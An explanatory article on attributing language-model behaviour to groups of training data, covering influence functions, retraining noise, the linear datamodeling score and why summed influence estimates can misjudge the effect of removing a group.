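# Attributing Model Behaviour to Groups of Training Data: Documents, Sources and Domains

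## What does it mean to attribute a model's behaviour to a group of training data?

Training-data attribution means estimating how much given training data changed a model's behaviour. Most of the work scores training examples one at a time. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu et al., 2025) treats this as the standard case and lists a smaller literature that scores groups of examples or whole domains. A group is any set of training examples that receives a single score, such as all the pages of one website or everything one company licensed to a developer.

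Developers want group scores because they choose data in bulk. *GRASP* (Min, Chen and Li, 2026) points out that curation means keeping or dropping coherent slices of a corpus, so a score for a single sentence is of little direct use. Auditors want to know where a biased or harmful output came from. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives accountability, the diagnosis of bias and fair compensation as reasons for tracing outputs to data. Compensation usually concerns groups too, since contributors tend to supply whole datasets. However, these users do not all need the same score. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) argues that data which helped form an ability may add little once the model has it. A score for past contribution may therefore be suitable for deciding payment but a poor guide to which data to buy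 next.

### Training in brief

A language model is a large mathematical function that gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its parameters are the function's adjustable numbers, often billions of them. The training loss measures how badly the model predicts its training text. At each position in the text, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so it is near zero when that probability is close to one and grows as the probability falls. The gradient lists the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training takes many small steps in the opposite direction, each computed from a small batch of examples.

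Developers usually train a model in two stages. The first, pretraining, uses an enormous general corpus. For example, *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on two passes through English C4, a web corpus of 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages and documents. Post-training then adjusts the pretrained model on much smaller and more carefully chosen data, such as example answers to instructions. One can try to attribute behaviour to data from either stage, but checking the answer by retraining takes far less compute for post-training.

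### From tokens to providers

The unit of attribution is the thing that receives the score. A single sentence of training text contains or belongs to many possible units. For example, a sentence about kneading dough on a baking website is made up of tokens, the smallest unit. The sentence is part of a passage, which is part of a document (the web page), which is part of the website. The page also shares a topic, baking, with pages on thousands of other sites, and a developer may have collected it as part of a dataset. If a language model wrote the page, that model is its generator. Whoever supplied the text to the developer is its provider.

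The broader levels of grouping do not nest. A topic cuts across websites, and one provider may own several sites or sell several datasets. *Generalized Group Data Attribution* (Ley, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) uses a formal definition that requires a partition, in which the groups do not overlap and together cover the training set. Scores for websites and scores for topics therefore come from two different partitions of the same corpus, and adding them together would count the same text twice.

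### The group effect

Call the training set $D$ and the group $G$. Train on $D$, compute some number $g$ from the finished model, and repeat with different random seeds to get an average. Then do the same with $G$ left out. The group effect is the first average minus the second:

$$\tau(G) = \mathbb{E}\big[g(\theta_{D})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[g(\theta_{D \setminus G})\big]$$

Here $\theta_D$ stands for the parameters that result from training on $D$. Ley and colleagues call $g$ a property function, and it can be any number computed from the parameters, such as the loss on one sentence, accuracy on a benchmark, or a measure of fairness that can't be split into separate contributions from individual test questions.

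The averages are needed because training is random. The seed sets the starting parameters and the order of the examples, so two runs on identical data with different seeds produce different models. In *f-INE* (2025), reshuffling the data was enough to change the scores that three standard attribution methods gave to the same examples. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats a trained model as one draw from a distribution of possible models, and calls the group effect a "mean influence". The mean can miss changes in how much predictions vary between runs. In a small regression task in that paper, removing one training point shifted the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more.

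An average over seeds also describes a training procedure, whereas a regulator or a court may care about the one model that a company released. Ilyas and Engstrom point out in *MAGIC* (2025) that anyone who could predict perfectly how each specific model would change could average those predictions to get the behaviour of the procedure. But knowing that average perfectly would not be enough to predict how a specific model would change.

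Comparing a model with one trained "without the group" requires deciding what, if anything, replaces the missing data. If a developer drops a large dataset and trains once through the rest, training is shorter, and the dataset looks important partly because it was big. Isonuma and Titov (2024), in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, therefore keep the number of training steps fixed, so that the remaining datasets make up the missing share. This makes the comparison relative, so a useful dataset can show a harmful effect if the data that replaces it is more useful. Matlin and colleagues distinguish three interventions: removing data, changing its weight slightly, and swapping one mixture for another. An estimate of the effect of one does not justify a conclusion about the others.

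The sign of an effect depends on the order of subtraction. From here on, an effect is the property's value with the group minus its value without the group, so a positive effect means that the group raised the property. A positive effect on accuracy means that the group helped, while a positive effect on loss means that it did harm. Mlodozeniec and colleagues subtract in the same order. Isonuma and Titov instead take the loss without the dataset minus the loss with it, so their helpful datasets have positive effects.

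### The influence-function formula

Retraining for every group is expensive. An influence function estimates the result from a model that already exists, using gradients. Deng and colleagues set out the derivation for one training example $z$ among $n$. Give $z$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$ in the training loss. If the loss has a single lowest point and training has reached it, that point moves at the rate $-H^{-1}\nabla \ell(z)$ as $\varepsilon$ grows, where $\ell(z)$ is the loss on $z$ and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Removing $z$ amounts to setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$. The chain rule then turns a movement of the parameters into a change in $g$, and in the with-minus-without convention the result is

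$$\tau(z) \approx -\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla g(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z;\hat\theta)$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The training gradient $\nabla \ell(z)$ is the direction in which the loss on $z$ rises fastest. Training on $z$ pushes the parameters the opposite way, which is why the formula has a minus sign. The inverse Hessian converts that push into an actual movement, which is small in directions where the loss curves steeply, because moving would raise the loss on the rest of the data, and large where the loss is flat. The query gradient $\nabla g$ measures how much the property changes as the parameters move in each direction. If $g$ is the loss on a test question and the two gradients align after this correction for curvature, then training on $z$ lowered that loss and the effect is negative.

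To check the formula by hand, suppose the model is a single number $\theta$, with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$ on each training value $z$, so that training returns the mean. Ten values have a mean of 5, and one of them is 14. Removing the 14 lowers the mean to 4, so its true effect on $\theta$ is +1. Its training gradient is 5 − 14 = −9, the Hessian and the query gradient are both 1, and the formula gives +0.9. The estimate is 0.1 too low because the formula treats removing a value as a tiny change in its weight.

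For a group, the sum of the members' gradients replaces $\nabla \ell(z)$, so the group's estimate is the sum of its members' scores. This estimate is called first-order group influence.

Published versions of the formula differ in sign. Chang and colleagues include the minus sign in their formula for the change in test loss from adding an example. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, omit it because they define influence as a reduction in loss. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, describe their score as the effect of giving an example more weight, but omit the minus sign that the derivation above produces. Anyone comparing numbers across papers has to check which sign each paper uses.

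Neural networks break the assumptions of the derivation because their losses have many low points and training often stops before reaching one. The Hessian is also too large to use directly. For 8 billion parameters it would have about 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so practical methods approximate it. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that, for long enough training, influence functions still approximate unrolled differentiation, which follows the effect of an example's weight step by step through the training run. Their proof does not need a loss with a single lowest point. Taking the derivative through the entire run works better. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes the resulting predictions of data removal as near-perfect, using an amount of compute comparable to training, and *MAGIC* needs that much again for every test question.

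### Causing, containing and resembling

Suppose a model answers that the moon is 3,475 kilometres across. People use the word "attribution" for finding the training data that made that answer more likely, the data that states the moon's diameter, or the data that merely looks like the answer, such as a page about a flight of 3,475 kilometres.

Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, call the first kind contributive and the second corroborative. A corroborating source need not be in the training data. A chatbot that searches the web after answering and then cites a page has found support for its answer, but *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) states plainly that this only simulates tracing. Resemblance is the easiest of the three to measure. Worledge and colleagues' exact-match test returns 1 if the output appears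 word for word in a source and 0 otherwise, and the flight page would score 1.

The passages that state a fact overlap with those that affect the model's answer, but far from completely. Chang and colleagues found that the passages which most affect a factual answer are often not the ones that state the fact. A group of documents can also state a fact many times and barely affect the answer. A website may state the moon's diameter a hundred times and still have a group effect of nearly zero, because every other astronomy site states it too and the model would have learned it anyway. Counting mentions would credit the website with the fact, even though retraining without the website would change almost nothing.

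### How researchers check an estimate

Retraining without the group, over several seeds, directly tests the definition, so every other check should be judged against it. Hardly anyone can afford to do this for a large pretraining run. Chang and colleagues instead use what they call a tail-patch. They train the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved passage and measure how the probability of the target answer changes. This does intervene on training, but adding one small step at the end is very different from removing a website before training starts.

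Park and colleagues devised the linear datamodeling score to test predictions about whole sets of data. Draw $m$ random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$ of the training data, all of the same size. Train a model on each and record the property. Separately, predict each result by adding up the attribution scores $\tau_i$ of the examples in that subset. The score is the Spearman rank correlation $\rho$ between the two lists:

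$$\mathrm{LDS} = \rho\Big(\big\{g(\theta_{S_j})\big\}_{j=1}^{m},\ \big\{\textstyle\sum_{i \in S_j} \tau_i\big\}_{j=1}^{m}\Big)$$

A value of 1 means the method put the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 means its order was unrelated to the true one. The test requires 100 to 500 trained models, so researchers use small ones. Min and colleagues used a 50-million-parameter model and a pool of 10 billion tokens. On average over five benchmarks, TRAK, which compresses gradients by random projection, scored 0.118, and TracIn, which adds up products of gradients over saved checkpoints, scored 0.174. Min and colleagues' own method, GRASP, which also penalises redundancy within a subset, did clearly better at 0.361, though its ranking still matched the true order only loosely.

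The score has three limitations for questions about groups. It depends only on rank order, so a method can overstate every effect tenfold without lowering its score. It also relies on effects adding up. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) constructs a case where every subset gets the same summed score, which leaves the correlation undefined even though the underlying model of the data predicts each outcome exactly. Finally, a random half of a corpus contains roughly half of every large website in it, so success at ranking such subsets is fairly weak evidence about the effect of removing a whole website.

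Planting documents in the training data gives an attribution test a known answer. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value, so the model could have learned them only from the planted documents. They then counted how many of those documents each method ranked at the top. TRAK recovered about 90% when each fact had one document, but under 10% when each had fifty. *DataDignity* (2026) runs a similar test with a fabricated encyclopedia, and adds "anti-documents" that a method must not mistake for the real source. But BM25, a keyword-ranking formula that does not use the model at all, did well throughout Yu and colleagues' test. A method can therefore pass by finding the documents that contain a fact, without any information about what the model learned from them.

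Unlearning is further training meant to remove the effect of chosen data from a finished model. Isonuma and Titov unlearn a dataset by gradient ascent, which updates the model to raise its loss on that dataset, and use the resulting change in test loss to estimate the dataset's influence. They checked this method against retraining. In one experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model learned four small synthetic tasks, two relevant to the test and two irrelevant. Unlearning correctly ranked the relevant tasks above the irrelevant ones, but it reversed the order of the two irrelevant tasks. Matlin and colleagues would use unlearning only to screen candidates. Suppressed behaviour can return when the model trains on unrelated facts, which suggests that the knowledge was still there. Unlearning can also damage related knowledge learned from other data.

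## Why can a group's effect be measured when a single example's cannot?

Models trained on the same data with different seeds vary, and this run-to-run noise hides small effects. One example among millions usually has a very small effect, but a group's effect can be large enough to detect above the noise. Scores computed without retraining also contain estimation errors, and grouping removes only some of them.

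### How many retrainings an effect needs

Suppose a developer trains $R$ models with a group and $R$ without it, then compares the average accuracy of the two arms on a benchmark. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of accuracy between runs on the same data. Each average has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{R}$, and the difference between them has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/R}$. If the group has $m$ examples and each raises accuracy by $d$, the group effect is $md$. For that to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for calling an effect real, each arm needs

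$$R = \frac{8s^2}{(md)^2}$$

runs. Take $s = 0.1$ percentage points of accuracy and $d = 0.0001$ points. Detecting one example then takes 8 million runs per arm. A coherent group of 1,000 such examples has an effect of 0.1 points, and 8 runs per arm are enough. If the members' effects have random signs, most of them cancel, and the total is typically only about 32 times one example's effect (the square root of 1,000). That group needs about 8,000 runs per arm. Size alone therefore helps much less than size combined with coherence.

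The threshold is lenient, because a true effect of exactly two standard errors would be missed about half the time. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) uses a stricter formula that gives a 90% chance of detection. It replaces the 8 with about 21, so the coherent group would need 21 runs per arm. Both formulas also assume that a group's effect is the sum of its members' effects.

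### How noisy language-model benchmarks are

A standard deviation of 0.1 points is among the lowest researchers have measured. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on 210 billion tokens each, changing only the random starting parameters. The table gives the standard deviation between the finished models on five benchmarks, and the number of runs per arm needed for a 0.1-point effect, calculated with the first formula.

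| Benchmark | Number of questions | Standard deviation (points) | Runs per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.12 | 12 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 0.39 | 122 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,165 | 0.87 | 606 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 1.75 | 2,450 |
| COPA | 100 | 2.04 | 3,329 |

Part of the difference comes from the number of questions. COPA has 100, so a single changed answer moves the score by one percentage point. Madaan and colleagues found far less noise relative to the score when they recorded the probability a model gave to an answer instead of whether the answer was right. That is encouraging, but attribution requires comparing the noise with the change that removing data produces, not with the score. A smoother measure may also change less when data is removed.

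In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) compared the noise in benchmark scores with the spread of scores between different models. They also looked for a way to estimate noise with less compute than repeated training. They trained twenty 1-billion-parameter models, ten with different starting parameters and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks that varied a lot between these runs also varied a lot between the last checkpoints of a single run, so researchers can use one run to find which benchmarks to avoid. On ARC-Challenge, accuracy ranged over 1.7 points within the last 30 checkpoints of training.

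Fine-tuning can be even noisier. Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same benchmark, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. Their largest measured effect of a change in data or training recipe was 6.3 points. By their formula, detecting an effect of that size would take about 11 runs per arm, and detecting a 3.2-point effect would take about 40. Both were beyond their budget. Nearly all of the spread comes from one bad run, since the other two scores differ by only 0.2 points. A standard deviation describes occasional failures like this poorly, and three runs are too few to tell how often they occur.

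### Removing noise instead of averaging it

Fixing one source of randomness does not necessarily remove much of the noise between training runs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained 300-million-parameter models on 200 million tokens and found a standard deviation in loss of 0.0082 when both the starting parameters and the data order varied. Varying only the starting parameters gave 0.0076, and varying only the data order gave 0.0072. Each estimate comes from five models, but either source alone seems to produce most of the noise. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) similarly found that the benchmark accuracy of 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens still varied substantially between seeds when the data order was fixed.

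Pairing a run that includes the group with one that doesn't works better when the two share some of their noise. If they use the same seed and their results have a correlation of 0.9, the number of runs needed falls tenfold. For example, *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compared 3-billion-parameter models with and without a preliminary stage of training on synthetic bracket sequences. Across three seeds, the average score without that stage varied by 0.5 points, while the gain from adding it varied by only 0.2, between 1.7 and 1.9. Three seeds were not enough to determine the effect on a grammar benchmark, where the change ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points.

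Pairing also reduces noise from the test. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the randomness in a model's sampled answers from the randomness in which questions the benchmark contains. Training more models doesn't reduce the noise from the choice of questions, but comparing two models question by question removes much of it and can reveal differences several times smaller than an unpaired comparison can.

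*MAGIC* goes further and fixes all the training randomness, so the model's outputs depend only on the weights given to the training data. A single example then has an exact effect on that model, with no run-to-run noise. The obstacle described above therefore applies to an example's average effect over runs. The number of fixed runs needed to estimate that average depends on how much the effect varies between seeds.

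Someone who has only the finished model can use a related design. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, train the model further with and without an example, then average the difference in results over different data orders. Both versions start from the same parameters, which removes one source of noise. However, this measures how sensitive the finished model is to the example, which could be quite different from what the example contributed during the original training.

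### What happens when researchers remove one example

*A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) used datasets small enough to retrain without each example in turn, one of 150 handwritten digits and one of 500 photographs. For each pair of a training image and a test image, it tested whether removing the training image changed the loss on the test image, using ten random starts and five late checkpoints per start. The p-values averaged 0.331 for the digits and 0.692 for the photographs. If removal had no effect, p-values from a well-calibrated test would average 0.5. Most pairs therefore showed little sign of an effect, even though one image in 150 is a far larger share of the data than one web page in a pretraining corpus.

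Most of the noise came from the starting parameters. When Nguyen and colleagues fixed these and varied only the order of the data, the average p-value for the digits fell to 0.025. It rose to 0.786 when they replaced the small network with a larger pretrained one.

Larger experiments gave similar results. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, trained image classifiers on 300 random halves of CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small photographs, with 40 seeds for each half. For the median test image, the variance between seeds was 3.43 times the variance between halves, so the seed mattered more than which 25,000 photographs the model was trained on. The ratio was 0.19 for a language model fine-tuned on question-and-answer pairs and 0.39 for one fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. Those two models started from pretrained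 parameters, which probably explains why the seed mattered less.

The CIFAR-10 ratio also gives a rough estimate for single photographs. If individual effects add up, the variance between random halves of $n$ examples is about $n/4$ times the variance of those effects. The variance between seeds is then about 43,000 times the variance of single-photograph effects, so detecting a typical effect would take about 340,000 runs per arm. The invented numbers in the first calculation therefore did not greatly overstate the difficulty.

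This noise also lowers the linear datamodeling score, which correlates predictions with retrained results. Vary and colleagues show that noise divides the true correlation by $\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}$, where $\lambda$ is the ratio above and $R$ is the number of seeds per subset. With the usual five seeds, even a perfect method would score only about 0.77 on CIFAR-10. They estimate the noise from as few as two seeds per subset and correct for it. The correction reproduced ordinary five-seed scores with two to five times fewer retrainings.

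Earlier researchers had found that influence functions fail to predict the result of removing one example, and some concluded that the method was broken. Mlodozeniec and colleagues attribute the failure to noise: removing one example barely shifts the distribution of trained models, so it takes many runs to see any shift. In Nguyen and colleagues' main experiment on the digits, however, none of the methods tested gave average estimates that correlated with the average results of retraining. The retrained averages were noisy too, so this does not show that the methods were wrong, but it gives no reason to trust them on single examples.

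### Errors that averaging cannot remove

Attribution scores also vary between runs, because they depend on the model used to compute the gradients and often on random approximations. If a group's score is the average of its members' scores and their errors are independent, the error shrinks with the square root of $m$, so averaging 100 scores would leave a tenth of the error. But these errors are rarely independent. The scores for one test question all use the same query gradient, model and Hessian approximation, so a fault in any of these affects many scores at once.

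Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of one score's error and $r$ the correlation between the errors of any two members. The error of the average then has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{m} + \left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)r}$$

As the group size $m$ grows, the error of the average score approaches $\sigma\sqrt{r}$, where $\sigma$ is a single score's error and $r$ is the correlation between errors. Even if $r$ is only 0.05, that limit is about 22% of $\sigma$, and a group of 20 is already at 31%.

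Averaging over a group cancels random errors, because some are positive and others negative, but it does not remove a bias that every example shares. Suppose a method adds 0.3 to the score of every example that has the same answer format as the test question, whatever the example teaches. The average over a thousand such examples is also 0.3 too high. A bootstrap interval, which resamples the group's members to estimate uncertainty, would narrow as the group grew and would not reveal the bias. A bias common to every group cancels when one group is compared with another, so the dangerous biases are those that affect one group more than the rest.

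Averaging the scores from several separately trained models removes errors specific to one model, but not errors that come from the method itself. Vary and colleagues used ten models to test EK-FAC, an influence-function method that approximates the Hessian with products of smaller matrices, on a language model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. It reached a linear datamodeling score of 0.464. Noise in the retrained results would have limited even a perfect method to about 0.96, so most of the shortfall must come from EK-FAC's attribution scores. Some of that error may be randomness that ten models did not average out, but much of it is probably systematic, and adding models would not fix that part.

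### Whether group scores are more stable in practice

Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *From Behavior to Provenance*, compared the stability of single and grouped scores. They trained a small model on 5,000 synthetic tasks to make predictions from tables of data. Each task had a record of the mechanisms that generated it, such as missing values or misleading shortcuts. They scored the tasks under different seeds and checkpoints and measured how well the rankings agreed. Then they grouped the scores by mechanism and measured the agreement again.

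| Method | Rank correlation, single tasks | Rank correlation, mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| TracIn | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| TRAK | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Similarity of representations | 0.70 | 0.72 |

Grouping helped every method, but only modestly, as Bouadi and colleagues acknowledge. If the errors had been independent and the mechanisms clearly different, averaging over many tasks should have helped more. Shared errors would explain the small gain, and so would mechanisms with similar true effects, since averaging then shrinks the differences between groups along with the noise. The experiment does not distinguish these explanations.

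Their removal tests are better evidence that coherence matters. Removing the 250 tasks with the highest influence scores lowered the model's average ROC-AUC, a measure of how well it separates two classes, by 0.013. Removing 250 random tasks lowered it by only 0.002, less than the standard deviation of 0.004 over four attempts. Removing the top 500 lowered it by 0.012, so doubling the group's size did not increase the effect.

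Stable scores can also be wrong. Similarity of representations ranked tasks fairly consistently, yet removing the 500 tasks it ranked highest did less harm than removing random ones. The problem was clearer in Nguyen and colleagues' results on handwritten digits, where the cosine similarity between gradients had an average p-value of 0.003 and actual retraining had 0.331. The score was consistent about effects that retraining could hardly detect.

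*f-INE* builds training randomness into its definition of influence. It measures a group's influence by how easily someone could guess whether the group was in the training data from a number computed from one trained model, such as the model's loss on a test question. When that number has a normal distribution with the same spread with or without the group, influence depends only on $\mu$, the group effect divided by the run-to-run standard deviation. The first formula then becomes $R = 8/\mu^2$. In the example with $s = 0.1$, $\mu$ is 0.001 for a single training example and 1 for the coherent group.

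Estimating $\mu$ by retraining would take as much computation as before, so *f-INE* estimates it from one run. At many checkpoints, it measures how well the test question's gradient aligns with the gradient of a batch that includes the group and with that of a batch that does not. It then tests how easily the two sets of measurements can be told apart. In an experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, researchers mixed instructions with a negative slant on Joe Biden or abortion into a fine-tuning set. Over three seeds, the coefficient of variation of the scores (their standard deviation divided by the size of their mean) was 64% lower than for LESS, a method based on average gradient similarity. *f-INE* also placed over 60% of the slanted Biden instructions in the top fifth of its ranking, compared with 44% for LESS.

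The recovery result is the more persuasive of the two. *f-INE* keeps the largest value of $\mu$ over many possible thresholds, which pushes scores away from zero. That alone can lower a measure that divides by the mean. The method also uses variation between checkpoints in place of variation between runs. One slanted instruction received a $\mu$ of 2.64. Taken literally, this means that one or two retrainings per arm would reveal its effect, but the experiment did not test this.

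### Whether good training makes single effects vanish

The same $\mu$ appears in differential privacy, a guarantee that adding or removing any one example hardly changes the distribution of models that training can produce. In the Gaussian version, $\mu$ is an upper bound on the influence of every example. With a bound of 0.1, detecting even the most unusual example takes about 800 runs per arm. The bound for a group of $m$ examples is $m$ times higher, so groups can still have large effects under private training even though individual effects are hidden.

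A broader argument is based on stability. Training is stable if replacing one example changes the model's loss on any question only slightly, by an amount that usually shrinks as the dataset grows. A model that has learned general patterns should not depend on any one example. On this view, better methods will not find large effects from single examples, because good training has removed them.

The argument is sound for training with a formal privacy guarantee, but ordinary training has none. Ordinary training may be stable on average and still depend heavily on a few examples. *f-INE* also notes that a privacy guarantee limits the worst case over all possible datasets, while influence concerns the dataset a developer actually used. We can therefore infer little about how much a typical example matters from a weak or missing guarantee.

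Rare examples are the clearest exception, because their individual effects can be large enough to measure. Suppose only one page in a corpus contains a certain phone number, and training on that page raises the probability that the model completes the number correctly from 0.01 to 0.5. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.1, one run with the page and one without it are enough to detect the effect. If fifty pages contain the number, removing one may change almost nothing, but the effect of removing all fifty would be easy to detect.

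Some experiments support such exceptions. In most of their experiments, Nguyen and colleagues found a minority of training and test pairs with consistent effects. *f-INE* deliberately mislabelled a fifth of a set of handwritten digits and found many of the mislabelled images by how strongly each one affected the model's loss on that same image. This makes sense, since the other images mostly teach the correct label. The effect of a single example is therefore hardest to measure when the property is broad, such as accuracy on a benchmark, and when other data teaches the same thing.

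## Does adding up individual influences predict the effect of removing a group?

For simple models with a single best solution, adding up influence scores ranks groups well but usually underestimates the effect of removing them. In neural networks, how well the sum predicts the effect depends on how accurate the scores are, how long the training run is and how similar the group's members are. The sum can be far too low for groups of near-duplicates. In the earlier example of a phone number that appears on fifty pages, accurate single-page scores add up to almost nothing, even though removing all fifty pages has a large effect.

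### Why the estimate is a sum

Removing a group can be treated as lowering the weight of all its examples together from 1 to 0. First-order group influence measures how fast the property starts to change as the weight falls, and assumes that this rate holds until the weight reaches 0. The group's starting rate is the sum of its members' rates, because the inverse Hessian and the query gradient are the same for every example. As *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* points out, one set of derivatives therefore gives a prediction for every possible subset.

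Adding up individual influences is safest when removing the group barely changes the parameters. This can be true of a large random group, because the remaining examples contain much the same information. But if a developer removes every Icelandic page from a corpus, the training loss loses both the gradients that favour predicting Icelandic and most of the curvature that constrained the relevant parameters. The influence function accounts for the lost gradients but still uses the curvature calculated from the full corpus.

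The earlier model that learned the mean of its training values shows how large the error can be. Removing one value in ten had a true effect of 1 and an estimated effect of 0.9. If we remove a quarter of the values, the estimate is three quarters of the true effect, whatever the values are. This proportion is the same for every group of that size, so the estimates still rank those groups correctly.

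### A test on 1,700 groups per dataset

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested whether real data behaves this way. They used logistic regression, which multiplies each feature of an example by a weight and converts the total into a probability, and added regularisation, a penalty on large weights. The training loss of such a model is convex and has a single lowest point, so it meets the assumptions behind the influence formula.

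The five datasets had between 1,800 and 55,000 examples and covered hospital readmissions, spam, object recognition, handwritten digits, and sentences about chemicals and diseases. For each dataset, Koh and colleagues built 1,700 groups (somewhat fewer for the digits) containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. They deliberately chose groups that would make the estimates as inaccurate as possible, and built them in seven ways:

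- examples with similar values of one feature;
- examples from a cluster with similar features overall;
- examples from a cluster with similar gradients;
- random examples from one class;
- random examples from the whole dataset;
- examples with large positive influence on the loss at a chosen test point;
- examples with large negative influence on that loss.

They retrained the model without each group and compared the predicted and actual changes in three properties: the model's prediction for a test example, its loss on that example, and its total loss on the removed examples (the self-loss). The self-loss estimate is not a simple sum of scores, because the self-loss is measured on different examples for each group.

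The Spearman correlation between predicted and actual changes was between 0.89 and 0.99 for every dataset and property. However, the absolute and relative errors were often large, and the predicted changes were usually too small. They were not reliably too small when removing a group lowered the test loss, partly because the loss flattens as the model's prediction improves, so a straight-line estimate can overstate the improvement.

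The correlation may partly reflect group size, which varied by up to a hundredfold, since larger groups tend to have larger effects. Koh and colleagues reduced this problem by including small groups with both high and low average influence, but did not eliminate it, because a group's total influence still grows with the number of members.

### Where the error comes from

Koh and colleagues explained the errors using the one-step Newton approximation, which recomputes the curvature after removing the group. Let $g_G$ be the sum of the members' gradients, $H_\lambda$ the Hessian of the total training loss including regularisation of strength $\lambda$, and $H_G$ the part of that Hessian that comes from the group. The two estimates of how far removal moves the parameters are

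$$\Delta_{\text{influence}} = H_\lambda^{-1} g_G, \qquad \Delta_{\text{Newton}} = (H_\lambda - H_G)^{-1} g_G$$

There is no factor of $1/n$ because this Hessian adds up the examples' losses instead of averaging them. The Newton estimate is exact for the parameters when the loss is quadratic, as in the example of the mean. It costs more, because every group needs a new inverse. The error of the influence estimate then splits into two parts:

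$$\text{actual} - \text{influence} = (\text{actual} - \text{Newton}) + (\text{Newton} - \text{influence})$$

The Newton estimate differs from the actual effect because the curvature changes as the parameters move. Koh and colleagues proved an upper bound on this gap that is inversely proportional to the cube of the sum of $\lambda$ and the smallest curvature of the training loss. In their experiments the gap was small on most datasets, though larger for hospital readmissions. Most of the influence estimate's error therefore came from its difference from the Newton estimate. For a test prediction that is linear in the parameters, this difference arises entirely because the influence estimate uses the curvature from before the group was removed.

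The simplest case is a group made of copies of one example. Suppose the copies supply a share $s$ of the curvature in that example's direction. The Newton estimate of the change in a test prediction is the influence estimate divided by $1-s$, so if $s$ is a quarter, the Newton estimate is a third larger. Regularisation of strength $\lambda$ keeps $s$ below 1, and the ratio of the Newton estimate to the influence estimate cannot exceed $1 + \sigma_{\max}/\lambda$, where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest curvature of the unregularised loss. On a graph of one estimate against the other, every such group lies between two straight lines, in a region that Koh and colleagues call a cone.

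They proved a similar bound for the self-loss of any group. Apart from a term that depends on third derivatives, the Newton estimate is at least as large as the influence estimate and at most

$$1 + \frac{3\sigma_{\max}}{2\lambda} + \frac{\sigma_{\max}^2}{2\lambda^2}$$

times as large. This explains why influence estimates of self-loss tend to be too small, but it does not explain why they rank groups so well. If $\sigma_{\max}$ is 100 times $\lambda$, the bound allows the Newton estimate to be 5,151 times the influence estimate. The permitted wedges in the experiments were often wide, yet the groups lay along a tight curve inside them. Stronger regularisation narrows the wedge, and the measured correlations did generally rise with it.

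### How the ranking and the sign can go wrong

The ranking fails when groups supply very different shares of the curvature. Suppose one group of identical points has an influence estimate of 2 and supplies 10% of the curvature in its direction, while another has an estimate of 1 and supplies 99%. The Newton estimates are 2.2 and 100, so the order reverses. Koh and colleagues demonstrated this with a small dataset of repeated points on two perpendicular axes. Every influence estimate was too small, but by such different amounts that their correlation with the Newton estimates could be low.

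When a group contains different kinds of examples, its summed influence estimate can even have the wrong sign. Suppose that removing a group changes a test prediction through one rare pattern and one common pattern, with influence estimates of +1 and −2, which sum to −1. If the group supplies 90% of the curvature for the rare pattern and 10% for the common one, and the two patterns do not interact, the Newton estimates are +10 and about −2.2. By these estimates, removing the group raises the prediction by about 7.8 instead of lowering it by 1.

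Koh and colleagues constructed a case where the influence and Newton estimates had opposite signs, using synthetic data with 120 training points in 60 dimensions. They searched for pairs of points where the two estimates moved the parameters in the most different directions, then calculated a test point that would expose the disagreement. They did not compare influence with retraining in this case. Because they designed the example to fail, it shows that a good ranking is not guaranteed, but not that such failures are common.

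The formula implies that errors are largest when little of the remaining data constrains what the model learned from the group. One example is a website that is almost the only source on its subject, which an auditor might well ask about.

### Labelling rules and crowdworkers

Koh and colleagues also studied groups that arose naturally. In the chemical-disease dataset, 28 rules, called labelling functions, had labelled sentences by whether a chemical causes a disease. Each rule could abstain, and the examples it did label formed its group. The predicted and actual effects of removing each group had a rank correlation that rounds to 1.

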